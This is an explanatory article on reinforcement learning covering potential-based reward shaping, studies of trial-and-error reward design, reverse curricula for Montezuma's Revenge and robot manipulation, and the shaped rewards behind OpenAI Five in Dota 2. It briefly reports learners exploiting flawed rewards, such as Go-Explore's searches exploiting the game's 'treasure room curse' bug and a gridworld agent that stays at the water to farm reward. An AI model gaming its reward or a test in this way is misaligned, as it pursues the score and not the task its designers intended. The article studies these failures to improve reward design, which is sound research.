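Suppose a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If it takes a wrong action at any step after the first, the estimate for that action becomes negative. The other action is still at zero, so the learner chooses it next time. If it takes the right action first, that estimate becomes positive and the learner keeps to it. Each of these 19 steps therefore adds at most one failed attempt, and half of one on average. The first step differs because the potential there is zero, so a mistake brings no penalty and the learner keeps guessing until it is right, failing once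 on average.

With shaping, the learner needs an average of 11.5 attempts, including the final, successful one, compared with 1,048,576 without shaping. If it also takes a random action one time in ten, it needs about 20.

The saving depends on the algorithm. GORP compares only total returns, which have not changed, so this potential gives it no help at all.

### A potential is a guess about values

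In 2003, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the same effect is available without any extra reward. Take two Q-learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but it starts with Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values in every state s. After an action, the first learner corrects its estimate by an amount proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

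where r is the task's reward and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Grouping each potential with the Q-value for the same state turns this into

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the second learner's correction. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates for as long as they train, and their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). Within a state that difference is the same for all actions, so it does not affect which action looks best. Greedy and ε-greedy learners behave identically in the two cases, as do those that choose actions by the common softmax rule.

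A potential is a guess, made before training, about how much return each state will lead to, and experience then corrects it. This is why potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is optimal but can still greatly speed up or slow down learning.

On the walk, even adding a constant to the guess matters. All four potentials in this table are zero when an attempt ends, so they satisfy the theorem. The last column assumes the same greedy Q-learner as before.

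| Potential during the walk | Reward for a wrong action | Average attempts to complete the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Fraction completed | Minus the fraction completed | 11.5 |
| 1 in every state | −1 | 19.4 |
| Minus the fraction remaining | Plus the fraction remaining | Never, unless the first attempt succeeds |

The last potential is the second one with 1 subtracted throughout, which makes it minus the distance to the goal, a common choice. A mistake on the first step raises the potential from −1 to 0 and earns a reward of 1, whereas the right action earns only 0.05. The learner therefore repeats its first mistake forever and never discovers that the best policy is still to complete the walk, for a shaped return of 2.

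The potential in the third row is 1 everywhere, so it contains no information about the route, or even about which states are closer to the end. It makes the learner optimistic about everything it hasn't tried, like the exploration strategy that completes the walk within 21 attempts. A right action earns nothing under this potential, so the learner may still try the wrong one on a later visit, but it does so at most once per step. Most of the apparent benefit of rewarding progress on the walk therefore comes from optimism rather than knowledge of the task.

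### When the guess is perfect

The potential in the third row equals the optimal value function, V*, because a learner following the best policy can expect a return of 1 from any step of the walk.

In any task, choosing Φ = V* makes the expected shaped reward for an action equal to

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

If the shaping potential is the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The learner then has to consider only its next reward. If it knows where each action leads, one step of lookahead solves the task. Otherwise it has to try the actions, more than once if chance plays a part. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) quotes a remark by Ng and colleagues that only the non-zero Q-values would then remain to be learned.

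The walk is unusual because V* is obvious before anyone has solved it. In chess, V* would say whether perfect play from each position wins, draws or loses, and a designer who knew that would have little need to train a program. Designers therefore have to approximate V*. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this in a gridworld where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They counted the squares between the learner and the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves, and used the negative of the result as the potential. In a second gridworld, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected. Both potentials rely on knowledge of the task. The first requires a map, and the second requires a list of subgoals and an estimate of how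 long they take.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee does not cover speed, and Wiewiora points out that learning can take a very long time. In goal-finding tasks, learning may take exponential time if the initial Q-values are too low, but it takes polynomial time if they are too high and the environment is deterministic. Since shaping is equivalent to setting the initial Q-values, a poor potential can slow learning in the same way.

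A potential can also reward moves in the wrong direction. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal may draw the learner into a dead end next to the goal. The learner loses that reward when it backs out, so it gains nothing overall from the dead end, but it still has to discover that the route is blocked.

Final states need care as well. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential added by the one before. When an episode ends, there is no next transition, so the final state's potential stays in the return. Suppose a task has two exits, one with a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the other with no reward and a potential of 2. A learner would choose the second. Setting both potentials to zero solves this, but it is easy to overlook because engineers often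 train with fixed-length episodes, which may end in any state.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps the final potentials. This sacrifices the guarantee for the shaped task for a stronger effect on learning speed, and the method relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy.

Researchers have also tried to make any shaping reward safe automatically. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any such reward into a potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change which policy is best. Their alternative phases out the shaping's influence during training.

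### Neural networks and changing potentials

Modern learners differ from the one in Wiewiora's proof, and Bahrpeyma reviews which guarantees still hold for them. The basic theorem does, because it concerns the task rather than the learning algorithm. The best policy is the same whether a table or a neural network stores the values. The equivalence with initial Q-values holds for tables, where changing one entry leaves the others alone, but it is less robust for networks, where an update for one state also alters the estimates for others.

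Many recent methods revise the potential during training, for example by basing it on the learner's own value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is also safe as long as the shaping reward uses the potential in force when the learner left the old state and the one in force when it reached the new state, because the terms still cancel.

Replay makes this harder to get right. Many learners store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the buffer fills up with shaping rewards from different versions of the potential. There are three obvious ways to handle them:

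- Keeping the original rewards preserves the cancellation, but the network has to learn from a mixture of old and new potentials.
- Recalculating both potentials for each stored step gives a valid shaping reward at that moment. However, the target moves again at the next revision.
- Recalculating only the potential of the new state breaks the cancellation, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the safe options. One suggestion is to revise the potential only at intervals and empty the buffer each time, but this discards data.

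Other parts of a typical system also cause problems. If the potential comes from the learner's value estimates, those estimates change the reward used to update them. Researchers have analysed this feedback loop for learners that store values in tables, but not for deep networks with replay. A learned potential will not be zero in final states unless the programmer forces it to be. Software that rescales rewards during training can also change the balance between the shaping reward and the task's own reward.

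According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards, without the guarantee that potentials provide. Studies that reported faster learning with potentials had mostly used gridworlds and other small systems.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Without a theorem to rely on, designers usually try a reward, look at the result and adjust. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design reward functions. Most were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, all from four US research universities.

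Each participant had an hour to train a learner in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The learner scored a point for each of 200 time steps on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

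Even so, 53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Of the submissions, 83% worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, because the learner collects 0.3 on nearly every step and avoids the risk of getting thirsty far from the water.

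This is the same mistake as in the bicycle example, and a potential would have prevented it. If the designer had given 0.3 for quenching thirst and subtracted 0.3 when thirst returned, the agent would have earned nothing by staying at the water.

The participants' comments suggest how such errors arise. Most (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that the learner would add the rewards up over time. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. On average, each participant tried 4.1 reward functions.

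Booth and colleagues also found that people fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A difference of only four time steps per episode counted as better, but some differences were much larger. With one version of Q-learning, a participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 over all of training, and the submitted one scored about 1,000.

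A larger computer experiment supports this finding. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the score the learners achieved. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. No person would choose many of these reward functions, but 107 that participants had written gave similar results. When rankings from four algorithms were compared in pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

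All of this comes from one toy task and only an hour's work. Professional engineers with more time might catch more of their mistakes, but published work on self-driving cars gives some reason to doubt this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward functions from earlier research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

Overfitted rewards also make it harder to tell what an algorithm contributes. If researchers tune a reward for a complete system and then remove one component, performance may fall only because the reward no longer suits the remaining components. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that can be tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers can then change the second freely and still compare results using the first.

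## Montezuma's Revenge learned from one recorded game

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change where the learner starts, which avoids the risk of rewarding the wrong thing. The best-known test of this idea is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer avoids monsters and collects keys and jewels in a labyrinth of rooms. The first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key at random is the product of the chances of getting past each obstacle. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, put the rate for random play at about one reward per half a million steps.

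Early deep reinforcement learning failed almost completely on this game. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) attributes this to ε-greedy exploration, because occasional random actions rarely produce the long, consistent movements the game requires. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues found that a strong version of DQN averaged 0.1 points. Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states raised scores to several thousand.

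### Working backwards through the recording

Salimans and Chen used a reverse curriculum built from one recorded game. It works as follows:

1. Someone plays the game once, and the software saves the complete state of the game at every moment.
2. The learner starts its attempts from a state near the end of the recording and trains with PPO, using only the game's own score as its reward.
3. The software counts how many attempts score at least as much as the recording did from that point on. Once 20% of them do, it moves the start a little earlier.
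4. This continues until the learner starts at the beginning of the game.

In the first room, for example, the learner might start right in front of the key, where one jump earns the reward. Later it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope.

The learner gets no reward for copying the recorded player. The recorded actions only fill the network's short-term memory just before each start, and the network is not trained on them. The recording therefore supplies the states along a good route, but the learner has to find the actions itself.

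The 2016 work on checkpoints had also started games from recorded states, but it did not move the start gradually backwards. Salimans and Chen found that the recording was hardly any use without this gradual change. They also tried moving the start on a fixed timetable, and concluded that adjusting the timing to the learner's success was crucial.

### Why the cost becomes quadratic

On the 20-step walk, a reverse curriculum takes about 40 attempts. Counting individual actions shows how the cost grows with length. Suppose the learner already knows the last k − 1 steps and now starts one step earlier. It guesses the new action wrongly once on average, which costs one action, then guesses correctly and completes all k steps. The stage therefore takes about k + 1 actions, and N stages take

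(1 + 1) + (2 + 1) + … + (N + 1) = N(N + 3)/2

A learner that always starts at the beginning needs 2^(N+1) − 2 actions on average just to reach its first reward.

| Steps in the walk | Actions to the first reward, from the beginning | Actions to learn the whole walk, in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 230 |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 860 |

Doubling the length of the walk from 20 to 40 multiplies the exploration needed by about a million without the curriculum and by less than four with it. Salimans and Chen tested a standard policy-gradient learner on the same kind of walk, and its training time grew exponentially without the curriculum and quadratically with it.

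This arithmetic holds only if the learner makes no mistakes on steps it already knows. A policy-gradient learner always keeps some randomness in its actions, so its chance of making a mistake grows with the length of the task. To complete a walk 20% of the time, it must be right 92% of the time at each step if the walk has 20 steps, and 99.8% of the time if it has 1,000. Salimans and Chen had to tune the randomness carefully, because too much kept the learner from reaching the required score and too little kept it from finding anything new.

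### What the program learned

Salimans and Chen made the recording themselves. They were novices, so they used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. They scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of playing time. That score is less than a tenth of the best that experts report without such tools. Training ran on 128 GPUs for two weeks and used about 50 billion frames, or some 26 years of play at normal speed. They could not afford to repeat the run, so it is unclear how reliably the method works.

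The trained program scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. Much of its play follows the recording, but it picks up more diamonds. It also takes a key that reappears after a while, which lets it continue by a different route. The program's makers had not known that the key reappears, so a program that only imitated the recording would have had no example to copy.

The game is deterministic, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Salimans and Chen therefore disturbed the program's play. When each action had a 25% chance of repeating the previous one, the average score fell to about 10,000. When the program took a random action 1% of the time, the average was 8,400. But with up to 30 idle steps at the start, most attempts still matched the recording's final score.

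The program had evidently learned more than a fixed sequence, since it could cope with a delayed start, but it seems to have learned to play well only near the recorded route. Salimans and Chen observed informally that human players also lose points under such disturbances, though fewer. 10,000 points was still more than any earlier program had scored under similar conditions.

The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen found no settings that got the learner through the whole curriculum. They suspect that part of the problem was visual perception, because they themselves found these games hard to play from the reduced screen image the network received, and larger networks helped somewhat.

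### Learning from the player's actions

Another way to use a recording is to train on the actions in it. Hester and colleagues combined imitation with Q-learning in a method called DQfD. Before it plays at all, the network trains on the recordings with two main objectives. One is ordinary Q-learning, using the rewards that the human player earned. The other is a penalty on its Q-values in each recorded state s:

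penalty = max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, human's action)

The margin is 0.8 for every action except the human's, for which it is zero, so the penalty disappears only when the human's action has a Q-value at least 0.8 higher than any other. Without the penalty, actions that the human never tried would keep arbitrary values, and Q-learning would spread the highest of these to other states. The recordings stay in the training data permanently, alongside the program's own games.

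DQfD learns values and actions together from the start, which guards against the loss of skill that Uchendu and colleagues saw with an untrained critic. In its first million steps, it outperformed the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 of 42 Atari games. The learner without demonstrations took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

On Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored about 4,638, far above the 576 from imitation alone but far below the five recorded human games, which scored between 32,300 and 34,900. DQfD beat the human's best recorded score in 14 of the 42 games tested, while imitation alone did not match the human in any of them.

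A successor, Ape-X DQfD, reached 29,384 on Montezuma's Revenge, close to its expert's best of 34,900. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) removed its components one at a time. Removing the demonstrations severely hurt performance in games with sparse rewards. In games that random exploration handles well, such as Seaquest, the demonstrations did not help or even hurt. Removing only the imitation penalty made little difference, which suggests that the recordings helped mainly by containing rewards the learner would not have found. Salimans and Chen's recording helped in a similar way, but Ape-X DQfD always started at the beginning of the game and did not need to restore saved states.

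### Go-Explore makes its own recordings

*First return, then explore*, a 2020 preprint by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues that was published in *Nature* in 2021, describes Go-Explore, a method that needs no recorded human game. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with the best sequence of actions leading to each. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that state, plays 100 random actions and adds any new situations it reaches. An ordinary learner has to play its way back to a distant room before it can explore from there, and its own random actions often make it fail on the way.

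The archive cannot hold every screen, so the program groups similar states into *cells*. In the basic version, a cell is a shrunken greyscale image of the screen, which requires no knowledge of the game. In another version, a cell records the explorer's room and position, plus the level and keys held in Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote small programs to read these facts from the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, they also steered the search towards later levels, more keys and positions with unexplored neighbours.

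The exploration phase produces only sequences of actions, which fail as soon as anything unexpected happens. A second phase trains a policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, using the best sequences from ten searches as the recordings. Training and testing both include randomly repeated actions.

| Version of Go-Explore | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Screen images only | 43,791 | 6,954 |
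| With knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| With knowledge of the game, never restoring states | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human, for comparison | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The knowledge of the game consists of which differences between screens matter for exploring. It includes no actions or route, yet adding it multiplied the score on Montezuma's Revenge by 40 and the score on Pitfall by 15. The Montezuma's Revenge score of 1.7 million exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million, even though the time limit on each game held it down.

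Even the basic version scored over four times as much as Salimans and Chen's program when actions were repeated. Much of that program's brittleness may therefore have come from training on a single recording without such disturbances, and working backwards does not seem to make a policy brittle by itself.

In the last version, the program learns a policy for returning to earlier states, so it needs no resets. It still far outscored people, but Ecoffet and colleagues call this method less efficient because the program has to play its way back each time.

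A search that makes its own recordings can also find unwanted ways to score. In the first *Go-Explore* preprint (2019), 57 runs solved the first level, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring sequence of actions exploited a bug known as the "treasure room curse".

### Growing a curriculum outwards from the goal

Reverse curricula are older than these Atari experiments. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes a 1996 project in which a robot learned to shoot a ball into a goal, first from close by and then from further away. Florensa, Held and colleagues automated the idea without demonstrations in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They gave a simulated robot arm a single example of a finished task, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg or a key turned in a lock.

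Short bursts of random actions from this finished state produce nearby states, and the arm practises from those. The algorithm keeps the starts from which the arm succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and takes random actions from them to find new ones. It also mixes in some old starts so that the arm can still succeed from them.

When the arm trained from all starting positions at once, it succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was nearly in place. With the curriculum, it learned to succeed from many distant positions. Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal, which made little difference with the ring but did considerable harm with the key, because a key doesn't enter a lock by the shortest path to the goal.

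The method assumes that the simulator can start from any state, that somebody can supply a finished state, and that random actions can lead from the finished state back to the ordinary starting positions. The last assumption fails if a step can't be undone, for example when an object breaks. A recording avoids this problem because every state in it was reached from an ordinary start.

### Robots from 2024 to 2026

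Work on robots has since extended Salimans and Chen's approach to several demonstrations at once. In *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024) gave every demonstration its own starting point, which moves back at its own pace. They compared this with other ways of choosing starts, using five demonstrations per task on simulated manipulation tasks:

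| Choice of starting states | Steps until success from the demonstrations' own starts |
|---|---|
| Any recorded state, at random | more than 1,000,000 |
| One shared pace for all demonstrations | 415,000 |
| A separate pace for each demonstration | 241,000 |

At the end of this stage, the policy works only from starting positions like those in the demonstrations, much as Salimans and Chen's program worked only near its recording. Tao and colleagues therefore add a second, forward curriculum, which favours new starting positions from which the policy sometimes succeeds. Of the methods they tested, only theirs could solve all of their main tasks with five or fewer demonstrations.

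In *DemoStart*, Bauza, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained an arm with a three-fingered hand to put a plug into a socket. The learner makes four attempts from a starting point and trains there only if some succeed and some fail. It tries the ordinary starting point first and moves to later points in a demonstration only when all four attempts fail.

The 20 demonstrations took half an hour to collect in simulation, and none showed the whole task. Twelve began with the plug upright, and eight showed only how to turn it upright. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same sparse reward never solved the task, while DemoStart had a 99.6% success rate in simulation. Hand-designed extra rewards did almost as well, at 99.2%, but produced such jerky movements that a camera-based policy trained to copy them succeeded only 20.4% of the time. The camera-based policy trained on DemoStart's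 movements succeeded 99.0% of the time in simulation and 64% on the real robot.

One pace for a whole set of tasks can also be wrong. In *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Aphale and Singh (2026) adjust the starting point separately for each *context*, such as a combination of object and goal, and make it easier again after repeated failures. They prove that even the best shared schedule can fail, because with a fixed budget of attempts, no shared schedule may suit both a context that needs a lot of practice from easy starts and one that needs hardly any. In one test that combined pushing an object with placing one on a shelf, a shared schedule ended with no success on the shelf task, while separate schedules reached 61%.

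However, such conflicts may be uncommon. In six ordinary settings, easier starts always helped, and in three of them training from the normal start made almost no progress. But in most of the six, a shared schedule did about as well as separate ones or slightly better.

*DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a reverse curriculum to produce training data for another policy. A simulated learner uses 20 human demonstrations per task to find its own solutions, with an extra reward for variety among successful attempts. A vision-based policy then imitates 3,000 of these solutions. Across four tasks, this policy succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and 78% on a real robot, compared with 40% and 39% for the best alternatives. Without the reward for variety, the learner settled on one fast solution, and policies that copied it had trouble recovering from small errors.

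Some recent work suggests that the backward order may not be necessary. In *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026), starts interpolated between the initial and goal states worked better than reverse curricula on the two simulated tasks compared. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a wide variety of automatically generated starts, one reward function for all its tasks and no explicit curriculum. Order may matter less when the starts cover the task well and computing power is plentiful, whereas Tao and colleagues had only five demonstrations and a million steps.

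### The need for a simulator that can be reset

All of these curricula, ordered or not, work only if the trainer can put the task into a chosen state. On a physical robot, someone would have to position the arm and every object before each attempt, perhaps with a plug already halfway into its socket. Tao and colleagues, Aphale and Singh, and Park and colleagues all name this as a limitation. The trained policy starts from the ordinary beginning of the task, so you can't tell from its score that it was trained from chosen states.

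Robotics researchers mostly avoid the problem by training in simulation and transferring the policy to a real robot. This requires an accurate simulator, and performance can drop sharply in the transfer, as it did from 99% to 64% on the plug task. Hester and colleagues designed DQfD for systems like data centres, which often have records of past operation but no accurate simulator. Uchendu and colleagues' guide policy also avoids the need for resets. For language models, resetting is easy because a partial solution can serve as the start.

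## Dota 2: a reward for everything good players value

Salimans also worked on OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2 that took almost the opposite approach. It played every game from the start and didn't imitate recordings, but it earned rewards for nearly everything that good players try to do. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists these rewards and much of the other knowledge that the developers supplied.

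In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Heroes who kill creeps or enemy heroes earn gold and experience, which make them stronger. Players see only the parts of the map near their team's units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. In that time, each of OpenAI Five's heroes makes about 20,000 decisions, usually choosing from thousands of possible actions.

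Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The developers trained it with PPO for ten months, which OpenAI (2019) estimated as 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them. Those wins include 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, some before play began. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

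OpenAI concluded that the fundamental improvement the problem had needed was scale. The system also started with a great deal of help.

### The reward table

The developers wrote the reward function at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
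| Destroying a barracks (a building in the enemy base) | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which delivers items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | That hero |
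| Change in health | 2 for the whole health bar | That hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | That hero |

Some entries reflect detailed judgements. A hero loses more reward for the same damage when its health is already low, with a loss of 0.56 for falling from full health to half and 1.44 for falling from half to zero. Killing an enemy hero has a reward of minus 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already earn so much reward that the developers wanted to reduce the total. Two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building comes gradually as it takes damage, so a team earns something even from an attack that fails to destroy it.

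Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say that its guarantee does not apply. One reason is that a hero that loses gold keeps the reward for having gained it, whereas potential-based shaping would cancel that reward. The reward for health is closer to a potential, since a hero that heals and is then wounded again earns no reward overall.

### Time, opponents and teammates

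Three adjustments turn the table into the reward that the network trained on.

The first concerns time. Heroes become so much stronger during a game that most of the gold and kills come late, and training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. The developers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10 min)

where T is the time since the game began. A barracks is worth 6 points at the start, 3.6 after ten minutes and 1.3 after thirty.

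Next, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so if both teams collect gold at the same rate, neither gains anything from it. OpenAI (2018) explains that this keeps the two sides from finding ways to both gain reward. Otherwise, two copies of the same policy might learn to gather gold without fighting, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist rode in circles. But a team can still gain reward by collecting gold faster than its opponents, without finishing the game.

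The last adjustment, *team spirit*, sets how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero dies at the start of a game and nothing else happens. The team's average reward is then −0.2, and the costs are as follows:

| Team spirit | Cost to the hero that dies | Cost to each teammate |
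|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose a hero could save two teammates by dying in their place. At a team spirit of 0.3, its own death would lower its reward by 0.76 and their two deaths together by 0.12, so it does better to let them die. At a team spirit of 1, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.4, so it does better to save them.

The developers eventually wanted full team spirit, because a team wins or loses together. But a shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it, so they started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it during training. Small experiments supported the low start. Training without any team spirit was fastest at the very beginning, and a value of 0.5 was fastest slightly later.

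### A tower now or a win later

The table gives a larger reward for destroying a barracks than for winning. The time adjustment reverses this after about three and a half minutes, before any team is likely to have destroyed a barracks. Discounting has a much larger effect in the other direction, because it shrinks rewards that are still far away.

Suppose a team can destroy an outer tower ten minutes into the game and will win twenty minutes later. The tower is worth 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35 to each hero. With a discount horizon of 180 seconds, which the developers used for their smaller experiments, the win is worth only 0.006. With 14 minutes, the longest horizon they used for OpenAI Five, it is worth 1.2, still slightly less than the tower. So for much of a game, the network was training mainly to collect towers, gold and kills, which leads to good play only to the extent that those things lead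 to wins.

In Dota 2, the shaped reward mostly matched the goal of winning, but not perfectly. When OpenAI resumed training a skilled version with longer horizons, its win rate rose, up to the longest horizon tried in that experiment (6 to 12 minutes). OpenAI also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's 159 million parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. It believes training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. Mistakes in the reward could also go unnoticed. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the version that first beat amateur teams that year had trained with a bug that gave a large penalty for reaching level 25.

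Berner and colleagues say that the system's style of play was "likely influenced by our shaped reward function", though they did not test this separately. Early versions favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later, and could not recover if they fell behind. The final version played more like people, but it moved heroes around the map more often and more readily used up items and slow-recharging abilities that human players tend to save.

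### Scripts, a short list of heroes and randomised games

Hand-written rules, not the network, determined which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought, which of those it kept ready for use, and where the courier went. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, based comparable choices on human games.

Over time, the developers let the network make more of the decisions that scripts had handled. Each change raised the level the network could eventually reach, but took engineering work and could disrupt what it had already learned. For instance, they let it decide when a dead hero should pay to return to the game immediately. At first it made this decision worse than the script had, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which everyone misused the option. The developers solved this by gradually increasing the share of games in which the network had this control.

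Some decisions were still scripted when the system played OG. In a Reddit Q&A hosted by team member nadipity during the public matches, a colleague said that the network had learned to choose which items to keep ready, but no better than the script did, and that the team had removed this ability before the OG match because training had become unstable. Learned item purchases had shown promise, but the team ran out of time.

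A script can also affect what the network learns. Players asked why the bots put four wards, items that reveal part of the map, in the same spot. The developers suspected that the purchasing script kept supplying wards and the network had learned to drop them to make room for better items.

The system also received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game at each decision, so it did not have to learn to read a screen. It played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, without the items that let a player control several units at once. With so few heroes, the developers could have the network estimate its chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams, then pick heroes assuming the opponents would make the best replies. Irpan (2019) points out in *OpenAI Finals* that this method fails with the full list of heroes, which allows more than 22 quadrillion pairings.

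It is less clear how much harder the full list would be to learn. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. But when the developers trained with up to 25 heroes before the OG match, the system's play with the new heroes rose to roughly the 95th percentile of human players and did not reach professional level in time.

Finally, the developers randomised the heroes' starting strength, the teams and the items in training games. The item changes drew on how often people buy each item, which was the only use of data from human games. The developers also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards the Aegis. At full strength, Roshan killed the inexperienced bots, which then learned to stay away permanently. With its health set randomly between zero and the normal level, the bots sometimes met a Roshan they could kill and learned it was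 worth attacking. This works like a curriculum, except that easy and hard versions come in random order.

Another of these measures was a penalty for being in the wrong lane. The bots had learned to move as a group of five along a single lane, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two. The developers began assigning each hero to random lanes for part of the game and penalising it for leaving them. At 0.15 per second, a minute in the wrong lane early in a game added up to a penalty nearly twice the size of the reward for winning. A later ablation suggested that the measure had helped little.

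### Training on wins alone

The developers also did a small-scale run in which the system received a reward only for the result of the game. In the same run, they lengthened the discount horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. This change was almost unavoidable, because at the start of the game, a win 45 minutes away would keep less than a millionth of its value with the shorter horizon, compared with 47% with the longer one.

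The developers measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on the results of games between different versions. Random play rates 0 on their scale, and a difference of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. A scripted bot that could beat beginners but not experienced amateurs rated about 100. The run without shaping reached 155, so it beat the scripted bot consistently, which surprised the developers. It learned much more slowly than the same system with shaping and seemed to play the early game less well, although it had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

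On the 20-step walk, a learner rewarded only for success almost never gets a reward. In Dota 2, one team wins every completed game, and when two copies of the same policy play each other, each side wins about half the time, so the result is informative from the first game, however badly both sides play. Learning is slow because a single result must serve as feedback on some 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes. The early decisions are furthest from the result, which may be why the early game suffered most.

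Shaping was therefore not necessary for learning to play Dota 2 at a basic level, but nobody knows whether it was necessary for beating the world champions. The version that beat them was rated 254, about 100 points above the run without shaping, and OpenAI never tried training at full scale on wins alone. Such a run might have stalled, caught up with the original, or even overtaken it by finding strategies that the reward table discourages. The experiment also changed the horizon along with the reward, and it kept other kinds of help, such as the scripts and the choice of heroes.

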